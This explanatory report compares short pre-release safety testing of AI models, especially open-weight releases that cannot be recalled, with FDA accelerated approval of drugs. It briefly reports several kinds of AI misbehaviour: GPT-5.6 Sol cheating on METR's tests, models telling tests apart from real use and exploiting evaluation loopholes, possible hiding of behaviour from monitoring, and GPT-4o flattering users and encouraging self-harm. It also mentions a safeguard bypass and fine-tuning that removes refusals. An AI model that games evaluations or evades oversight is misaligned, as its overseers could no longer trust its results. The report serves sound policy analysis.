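# Safety testing on a short deadline when an AI model's release cannot be reversed

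## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and how long testers get

Pre-release safety testing is meant to find out whether a new AI model could help someone do serious harm, or act harmfully of its own accord, before the public can use it. The developer does most of this testing. Outside evaluators do the rest, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do without human help. These evaluators usually have days or weeks to test a model. How much the short deadline matters depends heavily on whether the developer then publishes the model's weights.

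The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, many billions of them in a large model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can modify the model and run it on suitable computers. Most of the best-known developers keep their weights private. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are hosted, which means that users send requests to a company's servers and get answers back but never receive a copy of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

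Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. But the developer gives up control over how the model is used. People run the model on their own machines, so the developer cannot see what they ask it to do. They need no account, so the developer cannot cut off someone who uses the model to write malware. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it or recall the copies they already have.

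Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

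Publishing the weights also lets users remove most safeguards. Hosted models usually have filters that check requests and answers. A developer can release such filters with open weights, but users can leave them switched off. Refusals trained into the model are only a little more durable, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that keeping harmful material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. But a developer has to remove that material before training starts, long before any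 outside tester sees the model.

A developer who regrets a release can still slow the model's spread by halting downloads, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, and can make the old version obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Both measures work on people who have no strong preference for either version.

### A hosted model withdrawn and returned

A company that hosts its own model can still switch it off after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government ordered the company to cut off all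 foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

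The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account, says that with the right prompting the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor but trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

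Whether the order was justified is disputed. The Cato Institute objected that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Sexton (2026) similarly complained in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, that the order followed another company's tip to officials and was not based on a systematic evaluation. Whatever its merits, the order took effect the same day, which was possible only because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Had the company published the weights on 9 June, the Commerce Department could have told it on 12 June to stop distributing them, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working. Users could also have left the new classifier switched off, as they could other filters.

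Anthropic says that government and private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours over several weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The company warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably exist. It planned to catch those after release by monitoring use and keeping customer data for 30 days, which only a company hosting the model can do.

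### How long outside testers get

Developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had with a model. The most reliable figures come from evaluators who publish their own timelines, as METR sometimes does. For several other models, the most convenient source is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), a list that quotes system cards, the safety documents developers publish with a model. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, compiled the list. Miclchen only spot-checked it and advises readers to verify it against the originals, so the rows below that rely on it alone are less certain than METR's. The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), a news item that draws on the Financial Times.

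| Model | Outside tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruiting began about seven months ahead; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version of the model | METR; miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks ahead | METR; miclchen |
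| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | METR (2026) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (reported September 2026) | UK AISI | None; Anthropic declined | Ticong |

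These lengths measure different things. Some count the days a tester had access and others the days it spent working, and the two can differ even for one model. According to miclchen, the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, put METR's work at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Developers who gave generous access may also be more likely to mention it. The table does not show a steady decline, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. For Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI about a week, while a third tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment.

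Every model in the table is hosted. There is much less to report about open-weight models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR describes twelve of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and are labelled "No company involvement". METR does such independent work after release, so it had no time to test these models before release. One exception among open-weight models is gpt-oss-120b. METR gave OpenAI input on the risk assessment for that model, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). On this record, outsiders have the least documented time to test the models whose release cannot be reversed.

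The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers an official standard of comparison. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most serious risks and most methods. That figure is an example, and the Code allows less time where the risk or the method permits, so a short testing window does not by itself prove a breach. The promise of adequate time also covers independent outside evaluators, but a developer may do without them if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

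Still, 20 working days is a useful point of comparison, and only one row in the table comes close. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before its release on 7 August, but had to share preliminary results on 1 August. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays. UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for about a seventh of the 20 working days.

The Code also lacks signatures from many open-weight developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral, which publishes weights, among the signatories. It does not list Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models.

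The American limit comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which the government may have access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, roughly the European minimum. The access is for government agencies, so it does not change the position of private evaluators such as METR. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licensing or preclearance. In practice, the line between voluntary and mandatory has been less clear. Later that June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The Cato Institute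 calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

### Why the windows are short

Competition is the most obvious reason testers get so little time. Frontier models ship months apart, as Sexton notes, so a four-week wait can use up a good part of a model's lead over its rivals. The same worry shaped the executive order. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the original proposal gave the government 90 days. The White House called off a signing planned for 21 May over fears for American competitiveness, and the version the president signed allowed 30 days.

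A second reason is that the model is often unfinished when testing starts. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training, and the first one a tester receives may not be the one released to the public. METR's diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this affected a two-week testing window. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on the 7th. On the 11th it learned that the second would be the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th. Except where the published report refers to an early checkpoint, its results date from after the bug notice, which came only about two days before the draft. METR could use the earlier days to set up its tests and read through failed runs, but the nominal two weeks overstate the time it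 had with a model it could rely on.

Launch dates probably make this worse. If training runs late and the company has already told customers or partners when to expect the model, testing is the easiest stage to shorten. Developers do not publish the planning documents that would confirm this. In miclchen's list, Anthropic comes closest to admitting it, describing its arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as "fairly short notice".

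All three reasons arise because outsiders test hosted models before release by invitation. Anthropic could decline to give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that drew on confidential information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change any of the conclusions.

Longer testing windows would not answer every question. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. More days might have helped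 by giving METR time to repair tasks and run them again. But METR also wanted to know whether future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring. METR called this "impossible to validate" in ordinary pre-release testing of any length, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The developer of a hosted model can partly make up for a hurried test by monitoring how people use the model and changing or withdrawing it if a problem appears. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, and a few days of testing may provide most of the evidence anyone has beforehand. Testers and developers must decide what that evidence supports and how to make clear to readers that the results are preliminary. They also need to know what they can still do if a longer test, finished after the weights are public, produces a worse result.

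## What happened to drugs approved on early evidence

Drug regulators have let companies sell some products on early evidence for more than thirty years, and researchers have since counted how many of those products worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a company to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, or that it improves a measure known to predict one of these benefits. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts less certain evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases, and the company must prove the benefit while the drug is on sale. The FDA can take the drug off the market if the company fails to do so, but nobody can withdraw a model's published weights. Even so, these approvals are a well-documented case of releasing products before testing is finished.

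The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic. The trials that the law required were delaying treatment for people with a fatal disease, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). By the end of 2021 the agency had granted 278 accelerated approvals. The early ones were for HIV and other infections, but cancer drugs now account for more than 80%, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*.

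### How accelerated approval works

A drug qualifies for approval on early evidence only if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers patients something existing treatments do not. The company must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In cancer this is usually tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see on a scan fairly soon. Showing that patients live longer takes a longer trial and sometimes a larger one.

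The law requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for drug companies, gives examples of measures that exceed this standard and measures that fall short of it. Lowering blood pressure has prevented strokes in trials of many different drugs, so the FDA accepts it as grounds for ordinary approval. Reducing an infected patient's fever doesn't predict any effect on the infection itself, so it cannot support any kind of approval. Accelerated approval is for measures in between, whose link to a benefit is biologically plausible and supported by some evidence but not proven.

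The strongest evidence for a surrogate is that the earlier treatments that changed it most also helped patients most. A correlation between the surrogate and people's health is weaker evidence. HDL cholesterol, for example, correlates with heart health, but drugs that raise it failed to protect the heart as doctors had expected. Evidence can accumulate until a surrogate needs no further confirmation. The FDA used to give HIV drugs accelerated approval if they suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and it counted 48 weeks of suppression as confirmation. It now accepts the 24-week result for regular approval.

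The FDA decides case by case what counts as "reasonably likely", and its own staff sometimes disagree. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the 2016 approval of Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which the body cannot make the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be expected to help. In the trials the level stayed below 1%, and patients did no better on a walking test. The FDA approved the drug anyway. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug.

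Trials for accelerated approval tend to be small and short, so they can miss rare or delayed side effects. The surrogate does not reveal these either, because it predicts only the benefit. For example, a scan that shows a smaller tumour does not show whether the treatment could kill some patients in other ways.

After approval, the company must complete a confirmatory study. This is usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and it usually measures survival or another direct benefit. Sometimes the company applies for accelerated approval on an early reading of the surrogate, then continues the same trial until it can measure the benefit itself. If the study confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a regular one.

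The FDA may withdraw its approval if the study fails to confirm the benefit or if the company does not pursue the study diligently. It may also withdraw approval if other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes it with false or misleading material. The FDA grants and withdraws approval by indication, meaning the use of a drug for a particular disease and group of patients. A drug that loses one indication often stays on sale for others, and doctors can still prescribe it for the withdrawn use.

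### The 2022 reform

By 2022 many companies were late with their confirmatory studies. A government inspector found that the original completion dates had passed for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished studies. The FDA had also drawn heavy criticism for approving Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021. Its outside advisers had voted against regular approval, but the agency switched to accelerated approval, and three advisers resigned.

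Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The act lets the FDA require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves a drug. Once a doctor can prescribe the drug, patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. The FDA must also set the study's conditions by the day of approval. These can include a completion date and targets for recruiting patients. Companies now report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA must publish what they report.

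FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another draft guide, says that to count as "underway", a confirmatory trial must have a realistic completion date, enough progress and planning to make that date believable, and at least some patients enrolled. If the FDA expects recruitment to become especially hard after approval, it may require the company to finish enrolling patients first. The guide allows exceptions, such as for very rare diseases.

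The FDA has used the new power but also made exceptions. In March 2024 it turned down two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug, odronextamab, because the confirmatory trials were still in a preliminary safety phase. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States, even though the company did not have to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory study until early 2026.

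FDORA also set out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA must give the company notice and reasons, a chance to appeal in writing and to meet the head of the agency or a deputy, and an advisory committee hearing if no committee has yet considered the matter. The public can also comment, and the agency expects 30 days to be enough for the comments and for the company to file its appeal.

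Companies have contested only three withdrawals of accelerated approval, so there is little evidence of how well the new withdrawal procedure works. Under the old rules, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw approval of Makena, a drug against premature birth. Under the new rules, it took seven months with Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, which was 23 months faster than Makena but only four months faster than Avastin.

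In most withdrawals, the company gives up the indication at the FDA's request without contesting it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawn cancer indications since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, and note that the agency had begun this effort to remove indications before Congress acted.

The FDA does not always follow the procedure. In 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Patients on the drug gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 for patients on placebo. The FDA still granted regular approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency skipped the steps for withdrawal and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug. It later allowed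 the drug again for patients who could walk.

The FDA is also reconsidering how far to trust surrogates. In October 2025 the head of its drug centre said the agency would review past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with what happened to patients (BioCentury, *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words*, 2025). In 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness in general, which describes direct measures of benefit as "preferred when feasible" and surrogates as an alternative. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could mean a wider shift on accelerated approval if the final version keeps the wording. The FDA is still granting accelerated approvals, and its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* counts 12 new ones by 4 December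 of that year.

### How the cancer approvals turned out

By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, converted 139 of them to full approval and withdrawn 32, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The other 107, or 38%, had no final decision, though some of them were recent. Conversion does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown the drug to help patients, so these totals do not establish how often the early evidence was right.

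Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, looked at the confirmatory trials. They identified 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. More than five years had passed since approval for 46 of these, which were approved from 2013 to 2017. They counted a drug as beneficial if its confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

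| Result of the confirmatory trial | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life or better quality of life | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 (43%) |
| Neither | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 (41%) |
| No result yet | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 (15%) |
| Total | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | 46 |

The seven undecided indications had been on the market for a median of 6.3 years. Of the 19 that showed no benefit by this standard, the FDA withdrew ten and converted nine to regular approval.

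Some news reports made the results look worse than they were. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* opens with the statement that 57% of the drugs "failed to show clinical benefit in confirmatory studies". That figure represents 26 of 46 indications, but seven of the 26 had no trial result yet. Among the 39 indications with results, 20 showed a benefit and 19 did not. The success rate for all 46 would be 59% if the seven missing trials all succeeded and 43% if they all failed. The researchers' conclusion is easy to misread in the same way. They write that most of the drugs "did not demonstrate benefit" within five years, which is correct only because it includes drugs with no result.

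Most conversions to regular approval relied on weaker evidence than longer survival. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 indications in their wider sample that the FDA had converted. The agency relied on longer survival for 19 of them (40%). They class the other 29 (60%) as conversions on surrogate measures. In 21 of these, the drug had delayed the growth or return of the cancer. In seven, it had shrunk tumours, the kind of evidence that had earned most of these drugs accelerated approval. In the last case, Keytruda for advanced urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder, the FDA converted the approval despite a negative trial. Cliff warned in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the agency loses much of its leverage over a company once it converts an approval, because it can no longer easily insist on further trials or withdraw the drug.

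The confirmatory trial also often tested a different use from the one originally approved. Only 18 of the 48 indications were the same before and after conversion. Another 18 moved to an earlier stage of treatment, and most of the rest became broader. Companies have a practical reason to change the use, since patients who can already get the drug are hard to recruit. But a drug that works as a first treatment may not help the patients who received it under accelerated approval after other treatments had failed.

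Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. The true fall in time to withdrawal is probably smaller, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by the time they published, so any slow withdrawals from that year were not yet counted. Missing the slowest cases cannot explain why conversions took longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion instead fell, from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If that analysis grouped drugs by approval date, it also missed slow cases, because it could include the newest approvals only if the FDA had converted them quickly.

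Cancer drugs that take longer to confirm appear to benefit patients less. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer indications that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to full approval. The researchers graded each drug on a European scale that combines survival, quality of life and side effects. Drugs with a high benefit in the confirmatory trial took a median of 2.3 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Drugs that lengthened survival took 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for those that did not.

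The early evidence gave some indication of which drugs would be slow to convert. Drugs whose first trial had shown only a low benefit took 3.8 years, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning from the start took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for the rest. Tibau and colleagues conclude that patients and doctors should treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

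This pattern could arise without deliberate delay, because a small benefit takes more patients and longer follow-up to detect than a large one. Some companies may still delay when they expect bad news, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug has reason to be wary under either explanation. The seven results missing from Liu and colleagues' sample are therefore more likely to disappoint than the 39 already reported. Tibau and colleagues' study does not show how much more likely, because it excluded undecided indications.

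The largest difference they found was that conversion took 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun before the accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it had not. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials sooner, so an early start may not account for the whole gap. Still, the difference is the best support in these figures for the rule Congress adopted in 2022.

Deadlines alone have not ensured that drugs approved on early evidence are confirmed on time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved based on trials with no comparison group. Of the 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation in 2025, 18 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

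### How long patients waited for bad news

When a drug fails, it takes time for a trial to produce a negative result and more time for the FDA to act on it. Catherine Hwang and colleagues measured both delays for three cancer drugs that lost indications between 2020 and 2022, in a study summarised in The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*. The negative result came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later. With only three drugs and such wide ranges, these figures show how long the delays can be but are a poor guide to the typical case.

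Hwang and colleagues also used insurance records to track prescriptions, which rose after accelerated approval and fell once the negative results were public, even though the drugs remained available. Use of atezolizumab in breast cancer, for example, rose by 16 patients per million before the results and fell by 28 per million after them. Doctors may have read the results and prescribed the drugs less, or insurers may have stopped paying. Either way, publishing the results protected patients before the FDA had finished its work.

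Many people may take a drug that does not help them before the trial result arrives. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* covers 4,342 patients with five types of cancer for which the FDA had withdrawn accelerated approvals. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of the treatments these patients started used a drug that later lost its approval for that cancer. The share was about 36% before the negative trial result appeared and 16% afterwards. The share across all cancers would be lower, because the study included only cancers with a withdrawn approval.

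Makena is the best-known example of slow withdrawal. In 2011 the FDA approved it for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth, making it the only drug approved for that use. The approval was based on an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early sign of benefit in the patients themselves, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena*. The FDA required the company to run a second trial, which reported its results in 2019, three years late.

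RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* reports the results of the trial, which compared Makena with a placebo in 1,708 women in nine countries. Slightly fewer women on Makena than on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks (11.0% against 11.5%), but slightly more gave birth before 37 weeks (23.1% against 21.9%). The babies had serious problems about equally often in both groups.

The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The drug's maker asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022, according to The Hospitalist. Fortune (2023) reported that the company, by then Covis Pharma, repeatedly tried to keep Makena on sale while it ran more studies. The FDA made its final decision to withdraw the drug on 6 April 2023, about twelve years after approving it and more than three years after the failed trial.

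A recent withdrawal went much faster once the trial result was in. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people whose cancer had grown after chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on the older chemotherapy that doctors would otherwise have used. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced the result on 12 June 2026 and agreed to give up the approval for this use, which the FDA withdrew on 30 September.

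Patients waited six years for the result, and the withdrawal then took 110 days. Better withdrawal procedures can shorten only those 110 days. Fewer patients had serious side effects on Zepzelca than on the chemotherapy (35% against 64%), and the drug keeps a separate approval, based on a different trial, for use with another drug.

### What patients gained, and what a failed trial proves

Waiting for better evidence would also have led to deaths. The FDA gave Merck's Keytruda accelerated approval for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, in 2014 and full approval in 2015. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the drug has greatly improved ten-year survival compared with earlier treatments. Merck says accelerated approval brought Keytruda to patients about three years sooner, though that figure depends on when the company would otherwise have finished its trials.

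Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the years of life gained by older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people received each drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, then used the survival effects from the trials to calculate how much longer those people lived. About 179,000 patients gained some 76,000 years of life in total. The total is approximate because they had to infer both the patient numbers and the survival curves from limited data.

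Three approvals produced 68% of the gains: Keytruda and pemetrexed for the most common form of lung cancer, and nivolumab for melanoma. Of the patients, 45% took a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

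These results make it hard to judge early approval by success rates alone. A regulator could be wrong about half of the drugs it approves early and still do more good than harm, if a few of the others are as good as Keytruda. This argument is strongest for patients who will die soon without a new treatment, and much weaker for a drug like Makena, which healthy women took to prevent a preterm birth that might not have happened.

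Outside cancer, the record is somewhat better. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 indications approved between 1992 and 2018. The FDA converted three-quarters of them to regular approval, and patients got the drugs about four and a half years earlier. But one in five confirmatory trials did not meet the FDA's requirements. The agency also often added serious safety warnings after approval, when wider use revealed new risks.

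Defenders of accelerated approval also object to treating a failed trial as proof that a drug is useless. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* criticises Liu and colleagues on this point, arguing that survival is often the wrong thing to measure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give several ways a trial can miss a real effect. It may have too few patients, or include patients whose tumours lack the feature the drug attacks. Many cancer trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which shrinks the difference in survival because both groups end up taking the drug.

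The objection is valid, so some of the 19 indications without a proven benefit may still help patients, but it does not show which ones. Companies also have some control over the problem because they design the trials, and Tidmarsh has asked them to stop letting patients switch. Liu saw no reason why drugs already on the market could not go through more trials that measure survival or quality of life.

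Surrogates can also mislead in the other direction, when a drug acts on the tumour as intended without helping patients. Avastin received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the disease's growth. Four later trials found no clear benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment.

Sometimes the confirmatory evidence is mixed. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. In 2024 the confirmatory trials found no reduction in deaths or liver transplants, but patients on the drug did better than untreated patients identified from ordinary medical records. Some patients had also suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused regular approval but let the company keep selling the drug while the agency considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw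 Ocaliva, and the company did.

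## Where the comparison with drug approval holds and where it fails

A developer that publishes a model's weights after a few days of testing is like a company selling a drug under accelerated approval. Each relies on an early measurement that is supposed to predict a more important outcome, and people start using the product before anyone has checked whether the prediction holds. Most parts of the drug approval system have some counterpart in AI, though several match only loosely.

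| Drug under accelerated approval | Open-weight model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage | Score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks | Same role, but nobody has established how scores relate to harm |
| Outcome that matters, such as longer life | Serious harm that the model helps someone cause | A trial can count deaths, but testers cannot let the harm happen |
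| The FDA's decision to approve | The developer's decision to publish | The developer judges its own product |
| Confirmatory study | Fuller evaluation after release | Usually voluntary, and usually more test scores |
| Withdrawal of approval | None | Copies already downloaded keep working |

A fuller evaluation is a weaker check than a confirmatory study. It gives testers more time, tasks and computing power, but it still produces only test scores, so it is more like a second, larger trial of tumour shrinkage. A closer equivalent to a confirmatory study would give people the model and measure what they can do with it.

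*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

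Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the difference in results is a reason to doubt that a high score translates directly into laboratory skill.

Benchmark scores may still be informative despite Hong and colleagues' result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to reveal a moderate effect, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Still, there is no record across earlier models linking rising benchmark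 scores to rising harm, and that kind of record is the best support for a surrogate measure in drug approval.

### Why early AI evidence is weaker

Doctors agree on what it means for a tumour to shrink, but AI safety benchmarks with similar aims can give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, using up to 22 model versions, and found that the models' ranking depended on the benchmark. On one benchmark, a rule that always answers "unsafe" outscored five of the models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an analysis by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark barely generalised to others.

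Unlike a tumour being scanned, a model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Poor testing also has different consequences in the two fields. A drug company has to show that its drug works. A trial that is too small will often fail to show this, and the drug stays off the market. Pre-release AI tests mostly look for danger, and a developer that finds none has a reason to release the model. A short or careless test is more likely to miss dangers, so rushed testing tends to favour release.

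Developers can treat inconclusive test results as a reason to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for new models in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This works much less well for open-weight models, because users can remove most safeguards.

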